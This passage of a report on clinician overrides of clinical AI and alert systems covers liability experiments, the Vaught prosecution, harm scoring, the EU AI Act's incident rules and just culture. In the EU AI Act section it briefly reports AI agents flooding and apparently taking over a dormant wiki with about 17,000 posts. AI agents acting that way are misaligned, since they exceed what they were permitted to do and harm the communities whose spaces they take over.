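Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects the verdict. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a March 2026 experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75 percent found a failure in the duty of care. The figure fell to 53 percent when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. Recording an independent judgement first would thus give the doctor some legal protection, but would take time.

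Other experiments examined treatment advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's recommendation and the patient came to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

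The case concerned the dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). A doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose gave a nonstandard one, and vice versa.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | Dose given | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
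|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for one of the physicians' ratings, which must be 6.07 on a seven-point scale.)

All three groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected advice to follow standard care. That doctor had gone against both the AI and standard care, so the low rating does not by itself show a penalty for rejecting AI. The two doctors who gave the same nonstandard dose provide a clearer comparison. Americans and German physicians judged that dose more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, but the difference among German laypeople was too small to be reliable.

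When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting the advice got similar ratings in every group. A doctor who overrides unusual advice in favour of standard care therefore seems to take little extra legal risk.

These experiments cannot predict verdicts. Participants read short hypothetical cases, and Tacconelli and colleagues tested only one. They also told participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which a court might have to establish first. The average ratings were all above the midpoint, so participants did not, on average, consider even the lowest-rated decision unreasonable.

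The results still give doctors a reason to accept AI warnings they think are wrong. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State that patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests. None of the experiments tested whether jurors treat a doctor more leniently if she reported the override herself.

### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

The best-known American prosecution over an override concerned a computerised drug-dispensing cabinet that did not use AI. Its override function gave nurses access to drugs without the usual checks. The case is relevant because the nurse reported her own error and prosecutors later used her admissions against her.

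In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to get the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient due for a scan. Vaught couldn't find it in the cabinet, so she used the override and took vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* (2022) reports that she overlooked several warning signs, including that Versed is a liquid and vecuronium a powder. She injected the drug and left Murphey to be scanned. Murphey was brain-dead by the time staff discovered the error.

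Vaught told the treatment team about her error at once and later gave full accounts to her employer, investigators and the state nursing board, according to the Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022). The hospital fired her eight days after she reported the error, and the board revoked her licence. Police arrested her in 2019. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She received three years' probation (Reporting Texas, 2022).

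According to Consultant360's *Legal Pearls*, prosecutors argued that overriding the cabinet was part of Vaught's negligence, along with choosing the first drug that began with "VE" and ignoring a red warning cap. But a nurse educator from her unit testified that nurses commonly used the override at the time, Court TV reported. ISMP says nurses had used it to get almost two dozen medications for Murphey in the days before her death. Overrides that frequent suggest a problem with the cabinet or the workflow, though they do not explain why Vaught failed to read the label.

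At Vaught's trial, prosecutors played a recording of her interview with law enforcement, in which she said she had "probably just killed a patient". The privilege for safety reports would not normally cover such an interview, even if she had said the same thing in a protected report. A hospital that invites reports should tell staff which conversations the privilege covers and help them get legal advice before they speak to outside investigators.

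Nursing organisations predicted that the verdict would discourage reporting, but there is little evidence on whether it did. Many health workers already feared the consequences of making mistakes. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (2022) cites surveys from before the prosecution in which more than 45 percent of health-care workers felt that their mistakes were held against them, and more than 59 percent worried that mistakes stayed in their personnel files.

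Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024), in *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, interviewed eight nurses at one hospital between May and July 2022. The nurses agreed that the publicity might affect the timely reporting of errors, and one said she would be more cautious about overriding anything. Gabe Wardi, a critical-care specialist, told Fortune (2022) that a sizeable percentage of the nurses he saw had changed how they practised. These accounts show fear and some defensive behaviour, but showing a fall in reporting would require comparing the number of reports before and after the case. Dekeseredy and colleagues note that there are few studies of the case's effects.

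Kentucky was the first state to pass a law in response. The Kentucky Legislature's *House Bill 159* (2024) gives health-care providers immunity from criminal liability for harm arising from their services, except in cases of gross negligence or wanton, wilful, malicious or intentional misconduct. Both chambers passed it unanimously. The lawyers Byrd and Virgin (2024) point out that it does not stop civil suits. It might not have protected Vaught, because a prosecutor could have called her conduct grossly negligent. The immunity applies equally to nurses who report an error and nurses who hide one.

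### What confidentiality can cost injured people

A privilege that encourages doctors to report can also keep evidence from the people they harm. Suppose the tenth sepsis patient had died, and six doctors had already told the hospital in protected reports that the warning was useless after surgery. The family would want to prove that the hospital knew and did nothing. The six reports and the hospital's analysis of them might be the best evidence, but the 2005 Act would keep both out of a civil case. The privilege protects hospitals as well as clinicians, so a hospital could learn of a danger, fail to act and keep its knowledge secret.

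Keeping such evidence from a jury can hurt the reporter too. ISMP wrote that the jury in the Vaught case was allegedly not allowed to hear about similar errors at the same hospital. Whatever the legal reason, that evidence might have supported her lawyer's argument that she was a scapegoat for system faults.

Defenders of confidentiality usually reply that the law should protect the report but not the underlying facts. The family can still get the patient's medical record and probably the override log, and their lawyer can question the doctor under oath about what she remembers. Defenders add that without protection she might never have written the report, so the family would be no better off.

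This reply works well for facts in the log, such as the time between the warning and the click, but less well for facts that only the reports reveal, such as that several doctors had stopped reading the warning. The family can ask about those only if they suspect them. The claim that doctors would not report without a privilege is also a prediction about behaviour, which the surveys and interviews about fear support only indirectly.

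A hospital can reduce the conflict by promptly telling the family that the model gave a warning and the doctor closed it. It can also keep the log long enough to be used in a claim, and record in ordinary management files whether it decided to change the threshold. The 2005 Act allows a hospital to do a separate analysis of the same event outside the protected system.

The European aviation regulation requires safety and judicial authorities to agree in advance on how to balance the needs of justice against the continued supply of safety information. Its rules on discipline protect people who report and people mentioned in their reports, not their employers. A hospital could make the same distinction in its own promise by protecting the doctor from discipline without asking her or the patient's family to give up any claim against the hospital.

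## Classifying low-severity events

Two overrides can be equally harmless and still need very different responses. In the first, a doctor combines warfarin tablets of different strengths to make a nine-milligram dose and closes a rule-based warning about duplicate drugs. In the second, a doctor asks a language model about a new patient with rheumatoid arthritis, whose pill bottle says to take methotrexate every day. Doctors prescribe methotrexate weekly for this disease, and daily doses can kill. The model recommends refilling the daily prescription, and the doctor refuses. (The recommendation is real. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, obtained it from Claude Opus 4.7 in a written test case.)

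Neither patient is harmed, so a scale that measures only harm ranks both events near the bottom. But the hospital should find out the same day whether the second patient has been taking methotrexate daily, and whether colleagues have accepted similar advice. Review of the warfarin warning can wait, although someone should correct the rule behind it if doctors close the warning thousands of times a month. To tell such cases apart, reviewers need separate scores for the harm that occurred, the harm that was plausible, and how often similar events recur.

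### Scoring harm

Medication safety has an established scale for the harm that occurred. The National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), an American body, sorts errors into nine categories, which *Medication Errors in Psychiatric Hospitals* describes as follows:

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have caused an error |
| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient |
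| C | The error reached the patient and did no harm |
| D | The patient needed extra monitoring but came to no harm |
| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | Temporary harm that caused or prolonged a hospital stay |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | The patient nearly died |
| I | The patient died |

The scale has five levels for harmful errors, but most events fall below them. In *The impact of pharmacists' interventions within the Closed Loop Medication Management process*, a study at a German university hospital, 17.8 percent of events were in category A, 81.5 percent were in categories B to D, and only eight events (0.6 percent) caused harm.

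The same scale can measure plausible harm if reviewers assume that an error went further than it did. In *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, three senior neonatologists from other hospitals rated errors in intravenous feeding as if each had reached the patient. That assumption ruled out categories A and B. The neonatologists did not know what had happened to the children, so a good outcome could not lead them to underrate a dangerous error. A rating stood if at least two of the three agreed on it.

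For overrides, reviewers could ask what would probably have happened if the last person to catch the problem had missed it. In the methotrexate case that person was the doctor, and the patient could have died otherwise. In the sepsis case it was the nurse, while the warfarin warning involved no problem to catch.

Almost any event could conceivably have led to death, so reviewers should also score how likely that outcome was. *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews* paired the NCC MERP index with a separate probability score. Two pharmacists rated severity, and a third joined if they could not agree.

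To score recurrence, a hospital has to decide which events count as similar and compare their number with how often the system gave that kind of output. Nine false sepsis warnings out of ten is a much higher error rate than nine out of a thousand.

Multiplying the scores into one risk number would hide these differences. If a trivial event scores 1 and a potentially fatal one scores 1,000, a thousand closed warfarin warnings would count the same as one methotrexate recommendation. The warfarin warnings are a reason to improve the rule, but after the methotrexate recommendation someone has to check on the patient immediately.

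### A taxonomy of faulty alerts

These scores show how urgent an event is but not what to repair. For rule-based alerts, Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, built a taxonomy from 68 malfunctions at 14 American health-care sites. They collected the cases through interviews, surveys, and records of how often alerts fired and why users overrode them. They derived the taxonomy's four axes by sorting the cases by hand.

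| Axis | Categories and number of cases |
|---|---|
| Cause | Rule built wrongly 14; rule designed wrongly 11; new code or term missing from the rule 10; defect in the records software 10; error when moving rules between computer environments 7; unexpected type of value 6; failure of an outside service 4; text that did not match the logic 3; rule switched on or off by mistake 2; shared component changed 1 |
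| Discovery | User report 37; firing records 17; override reasons 5; testing 5; other 4 |
| Start | At launch 37; later 31 |
| Effect | Fired when it should not 33; failed to fire 18; wrong text or action 14; slowed the software 3 |

The causes need different repairs. In one case, an analyst entered the wrong minimum age for a chlamydia-screening alert, which then fired for girls who were too young. Correcting the number was enough because the design was sound. In another, the expert who specified a rule meant to cover all heparins, a group of blood thinners, listed only one type, so the rule would have missed patients even if the analyst had built it exactly as specified.

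The counts do not show how common each fault is, because most cases came from people who happened to notice and remember them. Wright and colleagues say users were much more likely to report a false alert than a missing one. At one hospital, an outside service that advised on scans sent no results for four days, and nobody complained. Automated monitoring caught the fault when an alert that had fired more than 1,000 times a day stopped firing. A classification that starts from overrides therefore needs a code for warnings that never appeared.

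The taxonomy has no axis for severity. Wright and colleagues considered adding one for clinical impact but had too little data. The taxonomy can therefore help a hospital find the right repair, but not decide which repair to make first.

Causes involving faulty data also apply to learned models, but "built wrongly" and "designed wrongly" do not, because a learned model, such as a sepsis model, has no written rule to compare a warning with.

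### Trigger, mechanism, clinical pathway and corrective action

Mui and colleagues propose a scheme meant for clinical AI in general, including language models. They modelled it on the morbidity and mortality conference, a meeting where surgeons review cases that went badly without assigning blame. Reviewers classify each event in four parts, shown here for the methotrexate case:

- The trigger is the condition that exposed the weakness. The patient's records were incomplete, and her pill bottle said "daily".
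- The mechanism is the process that produced the risk. The model deferred to the bottle and failed to recognise a well-known hazard.
- The clinical pathway is the effect on care, in this case an inappropriate recommendation that could cause severe harm if a doctor accepted it.
- The corrective action is the remedy. Mui and colleagues list several, including an automatic check on how often the patient takes methotrexate and a pharmacist's review of high-risk refills.

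Separating the trigger from the mechanism keeps a hospital from fixing only part of the problem. If reviewers blamed only the pill bottle, they might just ask staff to check old labels more carefully. The same mechanism could also lead the model to defer to a mistaken referral letter or discharge summary.

The framework also traces where risk entered between the tool, the user and the institution, but it has no severity scale. Its intake form has a single field for harm that occurred or could have occurred, although reviewers need to score the two separately. Investigators may look for similar earlier events, but recurrence is not part of the classification.

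Mui and colleagues tested the scheme on five cases in which a language model gave poor advice about medication. Two clinicians classified each case on all four parts of the scheme and agreed on all 20 classifications. Their initials match those of Sanjay Basu and Paulius Mui, who co-wrote the paper, so they would have known the scheme well. The labels were free text, and the paper gives no rule for deciding when two differently worded labels agree.

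The test shows that people who know the scheme can apply it consistently to short, clear cases. It is weak evidence that reviewers at another hospital would agree about a messy real event. Even with independent reviewers, five cases would be too few. If reviewers disagreed about some part of the classification in 45 percent of cases, they would still have about a 5 percent chance of agreeing fully on five in a row. None of the five cases tested how reviewers would classify an ignored warning. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme's reliability needs testing across reviewers, institutions and tools.

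### A compact coding scheme for overrides

The scheme below is a synthesis of these sources and the sample report form described earlier. It is untested.

| Field | Codes | Drawn from |
|---|---|---|
| User's response | Disagreed and went ahead; closed unread; did not see; followed and now doubts | Sample report form |
| System's output | Correct and relevant; correct but irrelevant; wrong; missing; uncertain | Alert taxonomy and medication-alert studies |
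| Trigger | A short phrase | Mui and colleagues |
| Mechanism (up to two) | Data or code; rule or threshold; model's reasoning; display or timing; user's habit or workload; unknown | Mui and colleagues; alert taxonomy |
| Harm that occurred | A to I | NCC MERP |
| Plausible harm | None, or C to I; probability low, medium or high | Neonatal and medication-review studies |
| Recurrence | Similar events in 30 days, out of all comparable outputs | Mui and colleagues' field for earlier events |

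Corrective action is missing because it is a decision the hospital makes after the review, not a feature of the event. It belongs in the same record, but reviewers who choose a remedy too early may then choose a mechanism to match it.

Here are the two overrides from the start of this section and the tenth sepsis warning, with invented figures for recurrence:

| Field | Duplicate-drug warning | Methotrexate advice | Tenth sepsis warning |
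|---|---|---|---|
| User's response | Disagreed and went ahead | Disagreed and went ahead | Closed unread |
| System's output | Correct but irrelevant | Wrong | Correct and relevant |
| Trigger | Two tablet strengths in one dose | "Daily" on an old pill bottle | Sepsis after a run of false warnings |
| Mechanism | Rule or threshold | Model's reasoning | Rule or threshold; user's habit or workload |
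| Harm that occurred | A | B | C |
| Plausible harm | None | I, high | I, medium |
| Recurrence | 2,100 of 2,150 warnings | First known case in 40 refills | Nine false warnings in ten |

The sepsis case needs two mechanism codes because the threshold did not suit surgical patients and the doctor had stopped reading the warning. If reviewers had to choose one, some would choose the model and others the doctor, so the hospital's totals would depend on who did the coding.

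A hospital should have two people code the same sample of events separately before it relies on the totals. If they often disagree on a field, that field needs clearer definitions or fewer codes.

### When minor events become an incident

Mui and colleagues say that each institution needs a defined threshold for escalating a problem to its leaders, the vendor or regulators, but they don't propose one. A hospital could start with four rules and adjust the numbers to its own records:

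- One event is enough if the plausible harm is permanent injury or worse and its probability is medium or high.
- Three events with the same trigger and mechanism within 30 days lead to a joint review if the system's output was wrong or irrelevant each time.
- If users close a true warning after a run of false ones, the whole run goes to review.
- A sudden rise or fall in the number of warnings leads to a check of the system, even if nobody has complained.

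The first rule would have caught the methotrexate advice at once. The second rule would have started a review after the third false sepsis warning, with seven warnings still to come, including the true one. The review might not have finished in time, since all ten warnings came within a week, but somebody would have known about the problem.

A fixed count suits a system that gives few warnings. The two Riyadh hospitals had about three medication alerts a minute, so a threshold of three would be useless there. A hospital with such a system could instead start a review when the proportion of irrelevant alerts in a checked sample rises well above its usual level.

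Once a cluster crosses a threshold, the hospital should open a single record for it and score the plausible harm again. Each of the nine false sepsis warnings scores low, but together they led the doctor to ignore the tenth, so the cluster should score higher than any single warning in it.

Clusters also depend on consistent labels. If one reviewer writes "fever after surgery" and another writes "threshold too low" for the same trigger, neither label may reach a count of three. Mui and colleagues suggest that new programmes begin with open notes on each case and then group the notes into recurring categories. A hospital would have to do this before its counts were useful.

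### What legal and international definitions leave out

The EU AI Act treats an AI system's incident or malfunction as serious only if it causes, directly or indirectly, one of four outcomes:

- a person dies or suffers serious damage to their health;
- critical infrastructure suffers a serious disruption that cannot be undone;
- someone breaches EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

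Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must report such incidents within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act neither defines a plain "incident" nor requires anyone to report one. The guidance lists misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples of incidents or malfunctions, but providers must report these only if they lead to one of the four outcomes. The Commission had not published the final guidance when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed the Act's progress in 2026.

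The word "indirectly" covers some cases of automation bias. In one of the Commission's examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and as a result a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. But the draft excludes incidents caused by unexpected user errors. If a patient died after a doctor closed a correct warning, the provider could call that a user error. The hospital could reply that alert fatigue made the error predictable, and the draft does cover reasonably foreseeable misuse.

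For medical devices, which probably include a sepsis model, Article 73 requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights. The EU's separate regulation on medical devices defines "incident" more broadly. That definition, which the draft quotes, includes use errors caused by a device's ergonomic features, so it might cover a badly designed warning.

Repetition matters most for fundamental rights. The Commission would limit reporting to infringements that significantly interfere with those rights on a large scale, such as a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of certain ethnic backgrounds. If a recruitment system keeps ranking qualified women too low and recruiters override it each time, no candidate loses an opportunity, so there may be nothing to report. Yet the pattern of overrides is good evidence that the system is biased.

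The number of events alone does not bring them over the threshold. In 2026 researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, Hennis (2026) compared the episode with each of the four outcomes and concluded that it met none. This is Hennis's reading, not a regulator's ruling, and the episode differs from AI-assisted decisions because the agents were not advising anyone.

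The Commission defends the high threshold on the grounds that a lower one would send authorities many reports that need no action from them. That is reasonable for a regulator. But the draft also describes the duty as an early warning system for harmful patterns, and authorities will not learn about patterns of near misses through it.

Other definitions differ mainly in how they treat near misses. The OECD reserves "AI incident" for events that result in actual harm and calls potentially harmful events "AI hazards". The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also defines incidents by their actual consequences. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents and use "hazard" for a condition of the system. They found no consensus definition as of July 2025.

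| Event | EU AI Act | OECD | Wei and Heim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors correctly close nine false sepsis warnings | Not a serious incident | Possibly a hazard | Not an incident; may reveal a hazard |
| A doctor closes a true warning and a nurse prevents harm | Not a serious incident | Hazard | Near miss, so an incident |
| A doctor rejects dangerous methotrexate advice | Not a serious incident | Hazard | Near miss, so an incident |
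| A wrongly low score leads a doctor to miss a fatal infection | Serious incident, but Article 73 exempts medical devices from reporting it | Serious incident | Harm event, so an incident |

The nine correct dismissals are not an incident under any of these definitions. The same near miss can be an "incident" in one system and a "hazard" in another, so a hospital that stored only the label would have to review its cases again whenever it sent them to a different body. If it stores the separate scores, it can work out each body's label and still count the events that none of them asks for.

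## Deciding who or what was responsible

Suppose a hospital never adjusts its sepsis model for surgical patients, and over several weeks a surgical doctor closes 40 false warnings. One night she closes the 41st after two seconds, without reading it, but this patient has sepsis. A nurse notices the sepsis an hour later, and the patient recovers.

The hospital has to decide how to treat the doctor, and just culture is a way of doing that. The hospital also has to decide what to repair and who should do it. Mui and colleagues propose a method for this that they call tool-in-loop attribution.

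### Error, risky habit and recklessness

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, described just culture for hospital executives in 2001. AHRQ PSNet's *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, a summary on a US government website, lists the four categories he used then: human error, negligence, reckless conduct and knowing violations. In a later interview, AHRQ PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*, he used three categories: human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour, with no separate category for knowingly breaking a rule.

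According to ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior*, a human error is unintentional. For example, a doctor might click "close" when they mean to open the patient's chart. At-risk behaviour is a choice by someone who does not see the risk, or who wrongly believes that it is small or justified. One of ECRI's examples is an experienced pharmacist who rushes past drug-interaction messages with barely a glance. A reckless person takes a risk that they know is substantial and unjustifiable.

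Closing the 41st warning unread was at-risk behaviour. It would have been reckless if the doctor had read it, thought the patient probably had sepsis, and closed the warning because her shift was ending.

Managers should console a person who made an error and redesign the system the person was working in. They should coach a person with a risky habit and remove whatever encourages it. Only recklessness justifies discipline. UMMS (2020), an American hospital group, tells reviewers to look for a system failure in all three cases.

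ECRI adds two rules that managers may find hard to follow. First, recklessness means disregarding a known risk, so a doctor is not reckless just because she broke a hospital policy of reading every warning. Second, managers should treat her the same way whatever the outcome, even if the patient dies.

The three categories do not fit an override that was reasonable but turned out to be wrong. A doctor may read the warning, examine the patient and have good grounds for disagreeing. The flowchart in *Just Culture Guide* (2017) includes a fourth result, "justifiable choice", for acts whose benefits, in the organisation's view, outweighed the risk. A scheme for overrides needs a similar category, or reviewers will have to classify sound judgement as error.

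To separate personal failings from shared ones, reviewers use the substitution test, which asks whether a similar colleague would have done the same. How strict the test is depends on its wording. In *Just Culture's shifting "line in the sand"*, Cromie reproduces an airline's version, in which reviewers ask colleagues whether they could possibly have made the same or a similar error. Almost any doctor could say yes to that. The British version described below is stricter because it asks whether colleagues would have acted in the same way. An override log can make the answer less speculative, since reviewers can count colleagues' responses to the same warning after a similar run of false ones.

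Conduct can pass the test and still be unsafe. In *Just culture*, Dekker (2008) describes an anaesthetist who meant to reverse a paralysing drug but gave the patient more of it. The two vials lay side by side in a drawer, with the same yellow labels and caps. When he told his colleagues, he learned that they had made the same mistake without speaking out. Their answers cleared him, but also showed that keeping such similar vials together was dangerous.

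### A decision guide from the NHS

NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025) puts these ideas into a fixed order. Managers may use it only when a review of a patient safety incident has raised concerns about someone's conduct or fitness to practise. That review must already be looking at the whole system, and a member of the safety team and a member of the workforce team must use the tool together. They then work through five tests:

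1. **Substitution.** Would peers with comparable experience and qualifications have acted in the same way? If so, the case goes back to the system review. If not, or if the reviewers are unsure, they check the person's training, background and supervision. A gap in any of these also sends the case back.
2. **Foresight.** Did an agreed protocol or accepted practice apply, and was it workable? If either answer is no, the case goes back.
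3. **Deliberate harm.** Is there any suggestion of recklessness, wilful neglect or intent to harm? If so, the organisation follows its own guidance and may contact the professional regulator or the police.
4. **Health.** Could substance use or illness have affected the person's actions? If so, the organisation follows its guidance on health at work.
5. **Mitigating circumstances.** If there are significant ones, action against the individual may not be appropriate. If there are none, the options include extra training, supervision and discipline.

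After a case goes back at either of the first two tests, the reviewers continue with the tool only if they still suspect recklessness, wilful neglect or malice.

AHCS's *NHS England launch "Being Fair" tool for fair responses to safety incidents* reports that the tool replaced a 2018 guide. Reviewers using the older guide, reproduced in EPUT's *A just culture guide*, first asked whether the person involved had intended harm. They now have to consider the person's colleagues and the protocol before discussing the person's motives.

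Reviewers of overrides could keep one useful rule from the older guide and assess each act separately. Closing a warning unread and failing to examine a patient who looks ill are different acts, and a doctor may have a good explanation for only one of them.

### Tracing where the risk entered

Mui and colleagues designed tool-in-loop attribution to avoid a false choice between blaming the AI system and blaming the clinician. Reviewers follow the event from the patient's data to the hospital's response, and note each point where risk entered or passed through unchecked. For the 41st warning, suppose they find the following:

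| Stage | Finding |
|---|---|
| Input data | The model receives pulse, temperature and blood results, but no record of recent surgery |
| AI output | The 40 false warnings had scores between 0.60 and 0.70; the true one had 0.88 |
| Display | Every score above 0.60 produces the same pop-up, and one click closes it |
| User's interpretation | The doctor assumed another false alarm and did not read it |
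| Workflow | She was covering two wards alone, and nobody else received the warning |
| Consequence | Antibiotics started an hour late; the patient recovered |
| Detection | A nurse happened to notice |
| Governance | Nobody counted false warnings; the ward manager heard two complaints and passed on neither |

The model had given this patient a much higher score than the others, but the display hid the difference. Reviewers would have missed this if they had looked only at the doctor or only at the model's accuracy, or if the hospital had not stored the scores. When such information is missing, Mui and colleagues advise reviewers to record its absence as a possible weakness in governance.

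### Both methods applied to the 41st warning

Reviewers using the NHS tool would probably stop at the substitution test. Suppose that, according to the log, nine of ten colleagues also closed the warning within three seconds after a similar run of false ones. The reviewers would then return the case to the system review, because nothing suggests that the doctor believed this patient was in danger. She should be coached about her habit rather than disciplined for it.

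If only one of the ten had done the same, the reviewers would next check her training and supervision, and then whether any protocol applied. A rule that doctors must read every warning may not be workable for someone who is covering two wards and keeps getting a warning that is nearly always false.

Her belief that the warning was useless was understandable but mistaken. If one warning in 20 were true, and each were independent of the others, a doctor who saw 40 warnings would find all of them false about 13 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 40). From her experience alone, she could not tell a useless warning from one that was right once in 20 times, which for sepsis would be worth reading. The hospital could have told the difference, because it had the warnings from every ward.

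The stages in the table also help reviewers to assign repairs. A reasonable rule is to give each one to whoever has the power to make it:

| Party | Contribution | Corrective action |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Supplied one threshold for all adults and a display that hides the score | Test the model on surgical patients; add recent surgery to the inputs; show the score |
| Hospital | Used the model on surgical wards without checking it there | Check past surgical cases and change the threshold; count false warnings every month |
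| Ward manager | Did not pass on complaints; left one doctor covering two wards | Forward complaints within a week; send high scores to a second person at night |
| Doctor | Closed the warning unread | Coaching about the risk; an invitation to help test the new display |

One true case is far too few to set a threshold, so the hospital should not raise it to 0.75 just because that would have removed all 40 false warnings and kept the true one. The next patient with sepsis might score 0.65.

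Mui and colleagues want every review to end with a corrective action, a named owner, a timeline and a follow-up plan. They also want the reviewing body to be independent of the system's developers and vendors, and to have the authority to assign and track work across clinical, technical and vendor teams. A hospital may not be able to make a developer retrain a model, but it can stop using the model on surgical wards until the developer does.

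The method does not divide responsibility into percentages. Reviewers can choose repairs without them, though a court deciding who should pay compensation might need them.

### When one person keeps overriding

*Managing a Pragmatic Just Culture Implementation* (Pont, 2019) describes repeated events as among the hardest to judge, and published advice on them conflicts. Under the *Just Culture Guide*, a person with a history of similar errors receives counselling or remedial action, and repeated error may count as at-risk behaviour. ECRI considers counselling, often the first step in discipline, neither warranted nor effective for human error.

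A doctor's total number of overrides is a poor measure of her conduct. Someone who works nights on a surgical ward may receive far more false warnings than her colleagues. Counting her confidential reports would be worse, because it would penalise her for being candid. Reviewers should compare her with colleagues who received the same warning for similar patients, and check how many true warnings each of them missed.

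Even that comparison can mislead when the numbers are small. Suppose 30 equally careful doctors each receive ten true warnings a year and have a one-in-ten chance of missing each one. About 7 percent of them, or about two doctors, would miss three or more by chance and wrongly appear careless.

Coaching is appropriate if a clinician misses clearly more true warnings than her colleagues and thinks the risk is small. As ECRI describes it, the manager helps her see the risk and finds out why she takes it. Repeating the policy is not enough, since she probably knows it already. Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics, gave clinicians using an AI assistant regular individual feedback, which could serve the same purpose.

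If a clinician acts on the true warnings and most of those she dismisses are false, the warning system is at fault. Coaching her to accept more warnings would make her decisions worse. The hospital should ask her which signs she relies on and test them against other patients' records.

Protection from discipline should end when a clinician knowingly takes a substantial risk that she cannot justify. That could happen on her first override, but a habit can also become reckless. Suppose the hospital has corrected the warning threshold, most warnings are now true, and her colleagues read them. A coach has shown her two patients whose sepsis she missed. If she still closes warnings unread, she can no longer say she thought the risk was small.

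If the hospital has not fixed a warning that is false 40 times out of 41, a doctor who keeps overriding it after a coaching session is not reckless. She is also not reckless if she remains unconvinced and gives clinical reasons, because the hospital can test those reasons on past cases. If the hospital does decide to discipline her, it should rely on the log and on witnesses, not on anything she reported in confidence.

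### The moral crumple zone

Reviewers may still focus on the doctor because she was the last person who could have acted on the warning. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this is a common result when people share control with automated systems. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, the nearest human operator in a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame for a failure she only partly controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

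One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, the wrong response to a stall. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the warning sounded again. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known of the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts.

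Elish does not deny that the pilots made mistakes, but she thinks the problem goes beyond scapegoating. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard the autopilot had not failed, which left only the pilots to blame. Reviewers could reason the same way about the sepsis model, concluding that the software worked since the warning appeared, and that the doctor therefore failed.

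Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the lawsuits targeted its manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that months of inquiry passed before the accidents became public. A doctor who dismissed a warning is in a weaker position, because the log shows when she could have acted.

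Elish chose her cases to illustrate the argument, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested a related idea in four experiments with about 300 to 600 participants each. Participants considered a mistake by a two-member team at a bank, with no indication of which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, they assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. This happened even when they imagined themselves as the human. They saw the AI as less autonomous, which helped explain the result.

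The studies used imagined loan decisions and were not preregistered, so the effect may differ among hospital reviewers. Mock jurors also judged radiologists more harshly for missing something that AI had found, which fits the same pattern. But people sometimes blame the machine. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites an experiment, based on publicised AI failures, in which participants attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it.

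Hospitals can create a moral crumple zone by how they assign work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's advice and takes the blame for a dangerous recommendation she missed. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that such oversight may exist only in name if the reviewer lacks time, evidence or authority.

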